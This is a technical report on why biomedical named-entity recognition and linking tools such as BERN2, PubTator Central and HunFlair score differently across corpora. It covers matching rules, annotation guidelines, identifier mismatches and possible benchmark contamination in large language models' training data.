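MedMentions' annotators linked names to UMLS, while the tools return identifiers from other vocabularies. For diseases and chemicals, Sänger and colleagues converted the gold annotations to the vocabularies of the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), using the cross-reference tables that come with UMLS. This worked for only 55.1% of the 35,014 disease mentions and 50.5% of the 38,037 chemical mentions. The most common concepts without an equivalent were very general, such as "finding", "diagnosis" and "proteins".

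Deleting these mentions from the gold annotations would be unfair, because a tool that marked "proteins" as a chemical would get a false positive even though the annotators had marked it too. The published version of the study therefore ignores any answer that exactly matches an unconverted mention. The preprint doesn't describe this rule, and its scores for chemicals and diseases are 0.8 to 2.9 points lower, while those for genes and species are identical. The rule probably accounts for the difference, but it didn't change the order of the tools.

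The chemical and disease scores still cover only about half of the annotated mentions, those whose concepts UMLS can match to the coarser vocabulary MeSH. Sänger and colleagues acknowledge that this favours tools that return coarse concepts.

BERN2 caused a different problem because it links about 65% of chemicals to CTD and the other 35% to ChEBI, another chemical database, and the team knew of no table for converting between the two. They changed their copy of BERN2 to use only CTD. Counting the ChEBI answers as wrong would have lowered its chemical score from 43.37 to 34.68, even though many of them may be correct. Neither score exactly reflects the performance a user would get from BERN2 as downloaded.

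The largest effect came from the mouse, which bent links to the mouse genus and BioID's annotators to the house mouse, as mentioned earlier. BERN2 chose a third entry, for an unspecified mouse. Mice make up 50.35% of the species mentions in BioID, so a tool that uses a different identifier for them can't have a recall above 50%. The preprint also gives scores for finding species names without linking them:

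| Species in BioID | Finding names | Finding and linking |
|---|---|---|
| bent | 64.9 | 10.4 |
| BERN2 | 60.8 | 14.4 |
| PubTator Central | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| HunFlair2 | 58.2 | 49.7 |
| SciSpacy | 43.9 | 37.1 |

By this measure, bent is the best of the five at finding species but the worst at finding and linking them. The mouse is the main reason scores drop for both bent and BERN2, though the figures don't show exactly how much of the drop it explains. If BERN2's species score rose to 60.8, its average would increase by almost 12 points.

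The mouse genus is precise enough for counting papers about mice but not for telling mouse species apart, so whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. A sensible precaution is to run every tool on a few documents first, look at the most frequent concepts, and decide how to treat such cases before scoring the rest. Some metrics give partial credit for an identifier that is close to the right one in the database's hierarchy. They would help with the mouse but not with genes, because NCBI Gene, the gene database used here, has no hierarchy.

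### Fixing the matching rule

A published tool's score on an unfamiliar corpus can depend strongly on what counts as a match. *A realistic assessment of methods for extracting gene/protein interactions from free text* (2009) compares two gene recognisers, BANNER and ABNER, on four corpora. Both had been trained on a different corpus. On ten full-text immunology papers, BANNER had an F1 of 83.4 and ABNER 78.3 under a loose matching rule. Under a strict one, BANNER's F1 was almost 30 points lower, at 53.9, and it no longer led ABNER, which had 54.0.

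Verspoor, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *A corpus of full-text journal articles is a robust evaluation tool*, ran BANNER, ABNER and a third recogniser, LingPipe, on CRAFT, a corpus of full-text papers. They used the models that came with each tool. CRAFT's annotators had used narrower classes than the tools, such as "gene", "transcript" and "polypeptide" (a protein chain), so someone had to decide which of these a tool's "protein" could match. The table shows BANNER's F1 on the 67 papers of the first release, under three of the rules they tried:

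| What counts as a match | F1 |
|---|---|
| Exact position, a limited group of gene and protein classes | 0.21 |
| Exact position, any class | 0.41 |
| Any overlap in position, any class | 0.56 |

BANNER's output is the same in all three rows. A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know the rule to tell how good the tool is.

When no part of a corpus was used for training, there's no reason to test on only one portion, which may happen to be easy. In the same study, Verspoor and colleagues set aside part of the release as a development set and tried to make it representative. Under the most generous rule, BANNER's F1 was 0.61 on that set, compared with 0.56 on all 67 papers, and the other systems also did better on the smaller set.

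In *Mutation extraction tools can be combined for robust recognition of genetic variants*, Jimeno Yepes and Verspoor (2014) tested five programs that find mentions of mutations in text. Their test corpus, Variome, consists of ten full-text papers on inherited colorectal cancer, with 118 mentions of specific mutations. They scored the programs under two rules, one requiring the exact position of each mention and the other accepting any overlap with it.

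| Program | Published F1 | Variome, exact | Variome, any overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tmVar | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| SETH | 0.72 to 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| EMU | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Open Mutation Miner | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| MutationFinder | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

(The published figures come from several corpora. tmVar and EMU also have scores of 0.94 and 0.89 on the corpus made for MutationFinder.)

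tmVar either lost 19 points on the new corpus or gained 3, depending on the rule. Open Mutation Miner located 64 of the 66 protein mutations but had the exact boundaries of only 7. Some programs leave out the prefix "p." in names like "p.Lys618Ala", and Variome's annotators included it. That hardly matters to someone who is collecting mutations for a database.

MutationFinder, on the other hand, did badly under both rules. It looks only for simple changes in proteins, so it missed all 52 DNA mutations. It also missed most of the protein mutations, including those written with three-letter codes, such as "p.Pro622Thr". Its published F1 of 0.89 comes from a corpus that covers only a limited set of protein mutations. (With 118 mentions, small differences between the programs in this table don't mean much.)

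Sänger and colleagues allowed a difference of one character so that tools wouldn't lose points over special characters. BERN2 still lost many points, because it often marks "AKT-1 gene" where the annotators marked "AKT-1". When the team counted any answer that contained the annotated name or lay inside it, BERN2's F1 for finding genes rose from 48.1 to 88.8.

The preprint also reports two other ways of counting. The first ignores position and compares the set of identifiers in each document, which suits people who want to index papers by topic. Counted this way, BERN2's gene score rises from 44.0 to 72.5, and HunFlair2's average lead over PubTator Central shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.3. The second, macro F1, gives every concept equal weight, so the mouse counts no more than a species mentioned once. PubTator Central leads on this measure, with an average of 35.3 against 31.9 for HunFlair2.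 HunFlair2's species score falls from 49.7 to 8.4, which means that most of it came from a few common animals.

Each way of counting suits a different use. Someone who wants to highlight names in a text needs exact positions, while someone looking for rare diseases should care most about macro F1. An evaluator can report more than one, but should decide in advance which one to judge the tools by.

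### How far the scores fell

Sänger and colleagues compare their results for two tools with the developers' published scores to show how much performance depends on the corpus. The last column of this table was added for this report and is calculated from the preprint's scores.

| Tool and entity type | Published score | Score on the new corpus | Found names linked correctly, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
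| BERN2, chemicals | 96.60 (BC5CDR) | 43.37 | 82% |
| BERN2, diseases | 93.90 (BC5CDR) | 48.54 | 79% |
| BERN2, genes | 95.90 (BC2GM) | 43.96 | 91% |
| PubTator Central, chemicals | 77.20 (NLM-Chem) | 32.05 | 81% |
| PubTator Central, diseases | 80.70 (NCBI-Disease) | 42.03 | 88% |
| PubTator Central, genes | 72.70 (NLM-Gene) | 86.02 | 97% |

The two scores behind BERN2's apparent 53-point drop on chemicals measure different tasks. The 96.60 is the percentage of names that BERN2 linked correctly when its developers gave it names that people had already marked. The 43.37 is an F1 score for both finding and linking the names, so every name that BERN2 missed or marked wrongly also lowers the score. Sänger and colleagues say that the figures aren't directly comparable and only indicate the size of the difference.

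Part of the gap would appear even without a change of corpus. In Kim and Kang's tests, BioBERT found the diseases in BC5CDR with an F1 of 84.3. If a linker got 93.9% of the correctly found names right, the F1 for both steps together would be about 0.843 × 93.9, or 79. BERN2's 48.54 on MedMentions is about 31 points below that, rather than the 45 in the table. This estimate is rough because BERN2 has a different recogniser.

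The last column gives a fairer comparison for linking alone. If a tool assigns an identifier to every name it marks, its F1 for finding names and its F1 for finding and linking them have the same denominator. Dividing the second by the first then gives the share of correctly found names that also got the right identifier. For BERN2 on chemicals, the preprint's scores give 41.79 / 50.81, or 82%. So its linking accuracy fell from about 97% to 82%, a loss of 14 or 15 points. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the names a tool finds are probably easier to link than the ones it misses.

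By this estimate, PubTator Central's linking didn't get worse on the new corpora. Most of the drop on chemicals and diseases comes from errors in finding the names. BERN2's F1 for finding chemicals in MedMentions was 50.8 and PubTator Central's was 38.5.

PubTator Central's gene score rose from 72.70 to 86.02 on the new corpus, even though the task had become harder. Many species have genes with the same name, so a linker has to work out which species a paper is about. Nearly all the genes in tmVar v3 are human, whereas only 48% of those in NLM-Gene are. A score on an unseen corpus is therefore not always a cautious estimate. HunFlair2's gene score probably benefited even more, because the tool links only to human genes and couldn't correctly link much more than half of the mentions in a corpus like NLM-Gene.

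### One corpus per entity type

The 2024 comparison uses only one test corpus per entity type, which Sänger and colleagues list among its limitations. An earlier test of HunFlair, the predecessor of HunFlair2, shows how much this matters.

Weber, Sänger and colleagues (2021), in *HunFlair*, compared their tool with SciSpacy, HUNER, tmChem, GNormPlus and DNorm at finding names in three corpora: CRAFT, BioNLP13 CG (on the genetics of cancer) and PDR (on plants and diseases). None of the models they scored had been trained on the corpus being tested. Two of SciSpacy's models were trained on CRAFT and BioNLP13 CG, so for each of those corpora they left out the model trained on it and reported the best score among the others. They also checked that the test corpora had no significant text in common with HunFlair's training corpora. HunFlair came first in seven of the eight comparisons, with an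 average lead of 7.26 points over the next best tool.

Sänger and colleagues later ran the same tool on their own three corpora, again allowing a difference of one character. Together, the two studies give HunFlair's F1 for finding each type of name in three corpora:

| Entity type | F1 by corpus | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | MedMentions 52.8, CRAFT 59.7, BioNLP13 CG 81.8 | 29.0 |
| Diseases | MedMentions 63.0, BioNLP13 CG 65.1, PDR 83.4 | 20.4 |
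| Genes | CRAFT 72.2, tmVar v3 83.2, BioNLP13 CG 87.7 | 15.5 |
| Species | BioID 57.6, BioNLP13 CG 76.5, CRAFT 85.1 | 27.4 |

Depending on the corpus, an evaluator could report that HunFlair finds chemicals with an F1 of 82 or 53. That gap is far larger than HunFlair's average lead over its rivals. Using a large corpus does not solve this problem. HunFlair2 found and linked 66% of the 19,298 disease mentions in MedMentions, and the margin of error with that many mentions is only about one point. But that margin applies to abstracts like those in MedMentions, not to PubMed as a whole or to hospital notes.

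The ranking of tools seems more stable than their scores, since HunFlair led on almost every corpus in the 2021 test. One exception was species, where the rule-based part of GNormPlus was 4 points ahead of HunFlair on BioNLP13 CG but 4 points behind it on CRAFT. Weber and colleagues also warn that this kind of test can be biased against tools designed for other annotation guidelines.

This variation also makes average losses less useful. Sänger and colleagues cite Giorgi and Bader (2020), who found that neural recognisers lost an average of 31.16% in F1 when tested on a corpus other than their training corpus. That is good evidence that in-corpus scores are generally too optimistic, but subtracting 31 from a tool's published score would poorly predict its score on a particular set of texts.

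Developers who can retrain their models can get several results instead of one by using leave-corpus-out cross-validation, as Galea, Laponogov and Veselkov (2018) did in *Exploiting and assessing multi-source data for supervised biomedical named entity recognition*. With five corpora, for example, a developer trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each corpus has been the test set once. The spread of the five scores gives some idea of how the method performs on unfamiliar text. A user with a finished model can't do this and has to look for more unseen corpora, even small ones.

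### Tests from 2026

*BELXTR* (Garda and Leser, 2026) presents a new linker and compares it with the linking components of PubTator 3.0. Most neural linkers turn a whole name into one list of numbers, which can obscure small differences between names. BELXTR keeps a separate list for each piece of a name, so it can match "α2" separately and avoid confusing "α2-microglobulin" with "β2-microglobulin".

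The comparison with PubTator 3.0 used BioRED as the test corpus. BELXTR was trained on all of the other corpora, except where they overlap with BioRED. AIONER found the names, each linker assigned the identifiers, and F1 was computed by comparing the set of identifiers in each document with the gold set. On genes, BELXTR had an F1 of 83.86, against 80.50 for the best earlier neural linker and 84.63 for PubTator's gene component.

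This is a fair way to compare linkers, since they all received the same names. But the scores are too high to estimate performance on new text, because AIONER's developers trained it on BioRED's training and development parts. Only the linking was tested on an unfamiliar corpus. The scores also ignore position, so we can't conclude that BELXTR beats HunFlair2's 76.75 on tmVar v3. Some of BioRED's abstracts came from GNormPlus and NLM-Gene, which PubTator's developers had used to train its gene recogniser, and even a slight advantage from that shared text could account for PubTator's lead of 0.8 points.

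For finding names without linking them, the zero-shot test of GLiNER-BioMed described earlier is broader. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats the full 2024 comparison with current tools, and doing so would require different corpora. For example, *CellExLink* (2026) describes a new tool for cell types that was trained and tested on five corpora, including BioID and CRAFT. Its training data includes 10,889 of BioID's 13,697 captions, so a new comparison on BioID that included this tool could use only the other 2,808.

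## Working out why a score falls on a new corpus

When a tool scores 87 on one corpus and 68 on another, it is tempting to conclude that it memorised the first. But a score can fall for at least five reasons, and several of them usually act together:

- The tool relied on names from its training data, and fewer of them occur in the new corpus.
- The new corpus covers different subject matter, such as another field, period or kind of text.
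- Its annotators followed different rules about what to mark.
- The tool and the corpus use different identifiers, or the evaluator applied a different matching rule.
- The new test is harder for every tool.

Whether the drop matters to a user depends on which of these caused it. Someone who indexes papers by disease can ignore a disagreement over whether the disease name in "female breast cancer" includes "female", but not a tool's failure to find new diseases.

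### Six disease recognisers on two corpora

Kühnel and Fluck (2022), in *We are not ready yet*, investigated such a fall in detail. They had built a search engine for COVID-19 preprints, and found that disease recognisers with published F1 scores above 85 did much worse on those articles. They then tested six recognisers on both NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR. The two corpora have training parts of similar size (593 and 500 abstracts), and BC5CDR's makers followed the NCBI-Disease annotation guidelines where they could. Kühnel and Fluck trained BioBERT and HUNER themselves and ran the other four tools as downloaded. They counted only exact matches. These are the F1 scores:

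| Tool | NCBI test, trained on NCBI | NCBI test, trained on BC5CDR | BC5CDR test, trained on BC5CDR | BC5CDR test, trained on NCBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 87.3 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| Stanza | 87.6 | 68.4 | 83.9 | 63.4 |
| HUNER | 85.1 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 67.5 |
| TaggerOne | 83.1 | 61.8 | 82.1 | 51.5 |
| DNorm | 81.4 | – | – | 57.0 |
| SciSpacy | – | 61.3 | 75.7 | – |

(The paper prints 83.07 for BioBERT trained and tested on BC5CDR, but the precision and recall next to it give 83.70. Its text also swaps BioBERT's two cross-corpus scores, 68 and 69.)

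Every tool scored lower on a corpus it wasn't trained on, by 19 points on average, and recall always fell more than precision. The model that Kühnel and Fluck fine-tuned on BC5CDR had already been trained on NCBI-Disease, so HUNER's 73.7 isn't a true cross-corpus score.

Kühnel and Fluck suggest that the models may have overfitted their training data, or that a single corpus of this size may not be enough to learn the task from. Their results don't show which explanation is right, but they help narrow down the causes.

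### Holding the test set fixed

The usual way to measure the fall is to test one model on its own corpus and then on another. BioBERT trained on NCBI-Disease scores 87.3 on NCBI-Disease and 68.8 on BC5CDR, a drop of 18.5 points. Some of that drop could come from BC5CDR being a harder test set.

Comparing two models on the same test set removes this problem. On the NCBI test set, the model trained on NCBI-Disease scores 19 points higher than the one trained on BC5CDR, but on the BC5CDR test set it scores 15 points lower.

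These leads could still partly reflect the quality of the training data, since one corpus may simply be better to learn from. With all four scores, an evaluator can estimate this too. Suppose that each score is the sum of a base level, the usefulness of the training corpus, the ease of the test set, and a home advantage *h* that applies only when the two come from the same corpus. If *u* is how much more useful NCBI-Disease is as training data, then:

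- on the NCBI test set, *h* + *u* = 87.3 − 68.0 = 19.3
- on the BC5CDR test set, *h* − *u* = 83.7 − 68.8 = 14.9

So *h* is 17.1 and *u* is 2.2. The same calculation with each model held fixed shows that the NCBI test set is 1.4 points easier. A harder test therefore explains almost none of the fall for this pair of corpora. The home advantage is 20 points for Stanza and 26 for TaggerOne.

The four scores can't show whether the effects really add together like this, because all four are needed to work out the four unknowns. However, a repeat of the experiment gave a result of similar size. Kopali (2024), in *Cross-dataset medical entity recognition*, trained BioBERT on the same corpora, and his scores give a home advantage of 18.6 points. For KeBioLM, a similar model that also learned from a medical database, the advantage is 16.5 points.

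Kühnel and Fluck scored only positions, so identifiers did not contribute to these 17 points. The figure still combines the effects of remembered names, subject matter and annotation rules.

Someone testing a downloaded tool may have no second model to compare it with. Published scores from tools trained and tested on the new corpus are a reasonable substitute. If those tools reach only 70, then 65 is a good result for a tool trained elsewhere. A new corpus can also be easier, as tmVar v3, whose genes are mostly human, was for PubTator Central.

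### How different two disease corpora can be

Leaman and colleagues compared the contents of the two corpora, using the MeSH terms of the articles and of the annotated diseases.

| | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | 90.8% before 2000 | 1968 to 2016 |
| Genetics and genomics | 28% of articles | – |
| Molecular biology and biochemistry | 17% | 6% |
| Chemistry and materials science | 5% | 15% |
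| Clinical specialties by organ system | 5% | 11% |
| Pharmacology | – | 6% |
| Largest disease branches | Congenital and hereditary (23% of annotations), tumours (14%) | Pathological conditions (20%), cardiovascular (17%) |
| Chemically induced disorders | 0.05% | 5.8% |

NCBI-Disease is largely about inherited disease and cancer, while BC5CDR is about the harm that drugs do. Chemically induced disorders make up 5.8% of the disease annotations in BC5CDR but only 0.05% in NCBI-Disease, which would be three or four of its 6,892 mentions. A model trained on NCBI-Disease has therefore been trained on almost no examples of a kind of disease that matters a great deal in BC5CDR. The abstracts' dates are harder to compare, because a range of years doesn't show how many BC5CDR abstracts are as old as those in NCBI-Disease.

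Kühnel and Fluck also compared word frequencies. Words that are common in one training set are often rare in the other, and neither set resembles a random sample of 500 PubMed abstracts. So a good score on either corpus is weak evidence that a tool will do well on PubMed as a whole.

Composition figures count what annotators chose to mark, so they can't separate subject matter from annotation rules. MeSH puts pain and necrosis in the "pathological conditions" branch, the largest one in BC5CDR. Cho and Lee (2019), in *Biomedical named entity recognition using deep neural networks with contextual information*, point out that BC5CDR's annotators marked both words as diseases and NCBI-Disease's did not. Part of the difference between the branches may therefore come from the annotators rather than the articles.

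The cleanest way to test whether a change of subject or period lowers a score is to vary only that. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) varied the period. CoNLL-2003 is a corpus of Reuters news articles whose test part dates from December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same days of December 2020, annotated them by the same rules, and used them to test more than 20 models trained on CoNLL-2003.

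The annotators mixed articles from the original test set in with the new ones and labelled them again, to check that they were following the original rules. Their labels matched the original ones with an F1 of 95.5, so differences in labelling could account for only a few points. An older neural network, a BiLSTM-CRF, lost 20% of its F1 on the new articles, while RoBERTa, a more recent language model, lost nothing. If the new articles were simply harder, both scores should have fallen.

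Liu and Ritter also tested whether 20 years of development on one test set had produced models that suited only that set. They shuffled the old corpus into new training and test parts and retrained the models. Most did slightly better than before, which counts against overfitting to the old test set. The age of the pretraining text mattered more. When they pretrained one component, ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011, its score fell by 1.4% on the new articles rather than 5.7%.

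Few comparisons are this well controlled. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests recognisers on company filings, financial news and tweets, and notes that these corpora also differ in annotation process, topic, date and density of names. Most pairs of biomedical corpora differ in the same ways.

### How much remembered names can explain

One way to check whether remembered names explain the fall is to score familiar and unfamiliar names separately, on both the new corpus and the tool's own. If recall within each group is the same on both corpora and only the proportion of familiar names differs, the score fell because a smaller share of the names in the new corpus are familiar.

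Kim and Kang's results give a rough limit on how much new names can lower BioBERT's recall. When trained and tested on NCBI-Disease, BioBERT found 90.5% of all mentions and about 82% of those whose names weren't in the training data. So if switching to other training data made every name new and changed nothing else, recall on the NCBI test set would fall by 8 or 9 points. In Kühnel and Fluck's experiment, it fell by 27 points, from 90.1% to 63.2%. By the same reasoning, new names could explain up to 12 points of an 18-point fall on the BC5CDR test set.

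The rest of the drop must have other causes. One is that new names are harder to find when they come from another field, because the tool has had little or no training on the words in and around them. This is a weakness in generalising, but it differs from memorising a list of names.

Kopali tried a more direct check by removing test sentences whose diseases were not in the training data. For BioBERT trained on BC5CDR and tested on NCBI-Disease, recall rose from 61.4% to 90.9%, so the losses were concentrated among unfamiliar names. With the corpora swapped, recall rose only from 64.7% to 69.5%. That model still missed many diseases whose names were in its training data, which points to differences in context or labelling.

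These figures are rough, because the "before" scores come from the test parts and the "after" scores from the development parts. F1 is also misleading here. It rose from 66.8 to 86.1 in one direction, but in the other it fell from 66.5 to 61.1 because precision dropped to 54.6%. The filter seems to have kept sentences that mention no disease, where every answer is a false positive, and these sentences made up a larger share of what was left.

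### Different annotation rules

Comparing the written annotation guidelines is a sensible start. *An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations* (Islamaj Doğan and Lu, 2012) lists the rules for NCBI-Disease. Annotators marked the shortest text naming the most specific form of a disease. They left out "male" and "female" unless the word identified a distinct form, as in "male breast cancer". They marked "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy" as a single mention, and they skipped general words like "syndrome" but kept "cancer" and "tumor". A tool trained on text annotated under different rules will lose points on phrases where the rules differ.

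However, guidelines don't always show what was labelled, so it is better to compare the labels as well. The NCBI-Disease guidelines allow signs and symptoms and give "back pain" as an example, but "pain" went unmarked. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced most differences between expert annotations in English, Danish and Bavarian corpora to ambiguous text and changes in the guidelines.

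Cho and Lee counted direct conflicts, meaning names that annotators marked in one corpus and left unmarked in the other. They found 19 among the 960 mentions in the NCBI test set and 83 among 10,875 in BC5CDR. After training on BC5CDR, BERT found 11 of the 19 anyway, and the other 8 were a tiny part of the roughly 450 mentions it missed on the NCBI test set. But this count covers only names that occur in both corpora and leaves out the false positives that a tool makes by marking "pain" where the new corpus's annotators didn't.

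Precision and recall can also point to a difference in rules. Kühnel and Fluck tested their BioBERT models on BioNLP13 CG, whose annotators marked only diseases related to cancer:

| BioBERT on BioNLP13 CG | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on BioNLP13 CG | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Trained on NCBI-Disease | 50.1 | 79.1 |
| Trained on BC5CDR | 48.6 | 75.2 |

The model trained on NCBI-Disease lost 7 points of recall and 36 of precision. It still found most of the cancers, but half of its answers were wrong by this corpus's rules. Many of these false positives are probably real diseases that the annotators had no reason to mark, and reading a sample would show whether this is so.

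On a set of 50 COVID-19 articles, the model trained on NCBI-Disease found only 30% of the disease mentions, even though the annotators had followed the NCBI-Disease guidelines. Kühnel and Fluck attribute this mainly to new diseases like COVID-19. Different guidelines don't always lower the score much. On a corpus about microRNAs, the same model scored within 3 points of one trained on that corpus, even though the annotators had used simpler rules and marked only nouns.

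A developer can test for conflicting annotation rules by training one model on both corpora. *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that combining corpora can introduce contradictions, since annotators of different corpora may label the same mention differently or skip it. If the contradictions are serious, the model trained on both should do worse than one trained on a single corpus.

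For proteins it did. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Investigating heterogeneous protein annotations toward cross-corpora utilization*, trained a recogniser on AIMed and then added the GENIA corpus to its training data. F1 on AIMed fell from 77.7 to 66.2, a loss of 11.5 points. Of the four sources of conflict that they identified between the corpora, two account for this loss:

- GENIA's annotators usually included the word "protein" in a name like "p21ras protein", and AIMed's usually didn't. When Wang and colleagues accepted any overlap as a match, the loss shrank to 5 points.
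- GENIA's annotators also marked protein families, such as "tumor necrosis factor", where AIMed's marked only specific proteins, such as "tumor necrosis factor alpha". Adding only the compatible kinds of GENIA label removed the remaining loss.

By contrast, accepting overlaps didn't reduce the 6-point loss for GENETAG, another protein corpus, but using only compatible labels cut it to 2 points.

Kühnel and Fluck's BioBERT model trained on both NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR scored 86.9 and 83.6 on the two test sets, almost the same as the models trained on each corpus separately. This suggests that the two corpora's annotation rules conflict much less than those of the protein corpora. It isn't conclusive, because the subjects are so different that a model could learn one set of rules for genetics abstracts and another for drug abstracts. TaggerOne, an older kind of model, lost 2 points on NCBI-Disease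 and 3.5 on BC5CDR when trained on both.

The most reliable check is to have people annotate the same documents under both sets of rules. *Negation's Not Solved*, a study of programs that detect negation in clinical notes, says that guidelines can't be compared directly without documents annotated this way. Even a few dozen would show how well a tool that followed one set of rules perfectly would score under the other.

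Comparing scores on different kinds of text within one corpus can also rule out annotation guidelines as the sole cause. Verspoor and colleagues report that tools sometimes performed very differently on abstracts and article bodies, although annotators had followed identical guidelines for both.

### Identifiers and matching rules

These causes are the easiest to check, because the evaluator only has to rescore the same output. The first step is to score the names without their identifiers. If that score is good and the linked score is poor, as with bent on mice, the problem is in the linking or the choice of database. The next step is to count any overlap in position as a match, instead of requiring an exact one.

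The gain from accepting partial matches on a new corpus is only informative when compared with the gain on the tool's own corpus. Accepting partial matches raised the score of Cho and Lee's recogniser from 85.7 to 93.4 on its own corpus, NCBI-Disease, where about 35% of its false positives were boundary errors. A gain of 8 points on a new corpus would be normal for this tool, but a gain of 25 would suggest that the new corpus's annotators drew boundaries differently.

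For linking, an evaluator can restrict the tool's answers to the database that the new corpus uses. *LongBEL* (2026), which presents a linker built on a large language model, does this in its cross-corpus tests. When trained on MedMentions, the linker chose the right identifier for 25.6% of names in a corpus of Spanish clinical cases, compared with 65.3% when it was trained on that corpus. The change of language presumably explains a lot of the 40-point gap, but a mismatch between databases can't explain it, because the answers were restricted.

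### Splitting the fall by calculation

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a general method for dividing a loss of performance into parts. It compares the model's errors on texts that could have come from either corpus. Let P be the training corpus, Q the new corpus, and S this shared kind of text. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on a text x under the labels of P, R_Q(x) is the same under the labels of Q, and E is an average over the texts of the corpus named beside it. Then:

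increase in error = [E_S(R_P) − E_P(R_P)] + E_S(R_Q − R_P) + [E_Q(R_Q) − E_S(R_Q)]

The first bracketed term is the drop in performance that occurs because the new corpus contains more of the texts that were already hard in the training corpus. The middle term is the drop on similar texts labelled differently in the two corpora, so it includes the effect of different annotation rules. The last bracketed term is the drop on texts that were rare or absent in training, and it doesn't separate the effect of new names from that of new subject matter.

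To find the shared texts, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two corpora apart, and give the most weight to texts it can't confidently assign to either. They tested the method on census records and satellite images. For a name recogniser, it would require labelled data from both corpora that wasn't used to build the tool, and an error measure that is an average over sentences, which F1 isn't. It would also work poorly on NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR if a classifier could tell which corpus nearly every abstract came from by its subject, because few texts would count as shared.

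### From pattern to cause

Most evaluators can explain much of the drop by rescoring the output and reading the errors, though reading them takes some judgement. Kopali counted the unmarked "VHL" in "VHL gene product" as an annotation mistake because VHL is also the name of a disease. But in that phrase it names a gene, so the annotators may well have been right.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
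|---|---|---|
| Tools trained on the new corpus also score low on it | Harder test | Compare tools on this test set only |
| Names score well, but names with identifiers score badly | Different identifiers, or poor linking | List the most frequent wrong identifiers |
| Accepting overlaps helps far more than on the tool's own corpus | Different boundary rules | Read 50 boundary errors beside both guidelines |
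| Precision falls much more than recall | Annotators marked fewer kinds of entity | Sort a sample of false positives by kind |
| Recall falls mainly on unfamiliar names | Remembered names or new subject matter | Compare with recall on unfamiliar names in the tool's own corpus |
| Recall also falls on familiar names | Different contexts or labels | Look up how the training corpus labels those names |
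| Models pretrained on recent text lose less | Change over time | Score older and newer documents separately |

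## Checking language models whose training data is undisclosed

Most of the checks described so far start from a list of the corpora used to train a tool. Outsiders can't compile that list for a large language model such as GPT-4o, because its developers gathered text from across the web and haven't disclosed what they kept. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (Zhao and Goto, 2025) cites news reports suggesting that such models' training data includes biology papers. An evaluator should assume that a commercial model was trained on any abstract that was on PubMed well before training ended.

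Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a language model's training data. For extraction tasks, the term covers two very different situations. The training data may include only the abstracts, which PubMed provides without gold annotations, or it may include the annotations too.

### Seeing the text and seeing the labels

In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) distinguish leaks of text, leaks of labels, and leaks of both. Exam questions often leak along with their answers because websites tend to print them together. With a corpus like BC5CDR, the abstracts are on PubMed but the annotations are in a separate file, so the text can leak without the labels.

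A model that has seen the sirolimus abstract on PubMed but not its annotations may handle the abstract's vocabulary a little better. But the abstract doesn't show whether BC5CDR's annotators marked the shorter name "capillary leak", or where they placed the start and end of each name. BioBERT's pretraining on PubMed gave it the same kind of exposure, and researchers still accept its scores. If a model has also seen the annotations, its score could be as misleading as that of any other tool tested on its training data.

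Several public sources fall in between, because they reveal part of the answer:

| Source in the training data | What a model could learn from it | Scores most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract alone | Vocabulary and names | None by much |
| The PubMed record with its MeSH index terms | Some of the main diseases and chemicals | Normalisation scored per document |
| A database that cites the article, such as CTD | Which entities are related | Relation extraction |
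| PubTator's annotations of the abstract | Approximate positions, types and identifiers | Recognition and normalisation |
| The corpus's annotation file | Every gold annotation | All |

PubTator's output deserves more attention as a possible source of leakage. Its answers probably match the gold annotations unusually well on abstracts that its own models were trained on, so a language model trained on those answers would have seen something close to the gold annotations without seeing the corpus.

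### Are annotation files on FTP servers safe?

Zhao and Goto tested GPT-4o on seven biomedical benchmarks and considered whether it might have seen the answers. They looked at how the makers of open training datasets collect their text, and concluded that contamination is relatively unlikely for corpora, such as BioRED, that are stored on FTP servers in annotation formats. The programs that collect training text mostly gather web pages rather than the downloadable files that FTP servers store.

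The model's errors fit this argument. With a short instruction and three random examples, GPT-4o had an F1 of 51.9 for diseases in BC5CDR and 67.6 in NCBI-Disease, far below what it could score by reproducing memorised annotations. An earlier model, GPT-4, marked "deficiency" as a disease in an NCBI-Disease abstract, although the guidelines forbid marking that word alone. It also returned an average of 2.88 chemical-disease relations per BC5CDR test abstract, compared with 2.16 in the gold annotations. These look like the errors of someone who knows medicine but hasn't read the annotation guidelines. When Zhao and Goto supplied the relevant guideline passages and let GPT-4o reason before giving its structured answer, F1 rose to 76.0 and 81.0. The best fine-tuned models still did better, at 86.6 and 89.7.

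However, a low score can't prove that a model never saw the labels, and they can reach the web by other routes:

- **Copies.** Researchers often copy corpora to code repositories and dataset sites. Zhao and Goto posted the data for their own study on GitHub. Once a copy is on the open web, the location of the original no longer matters.
- **Papers about the corpus.** Error analyses print correct answers. Zhao and Goto list the right chemical-disease pairs for one BC5CDR abstract, and Gu and colleagues print the identifiers for the sirolimus abstract. This exposes only a few items.
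- **Databases.** Zhao and Goto give a counterexample of their own, LitCovid, a collection of COVID-19 papers sorted by topic. Its website shows the topic labels for each article. BC5CDR's relation labels came largely from CTD, which is also public.

The file format also makes a leak worse. PubTator's format places the annotations directly below each title and abstract, so training on a copy would expose a model to the text and labels together.

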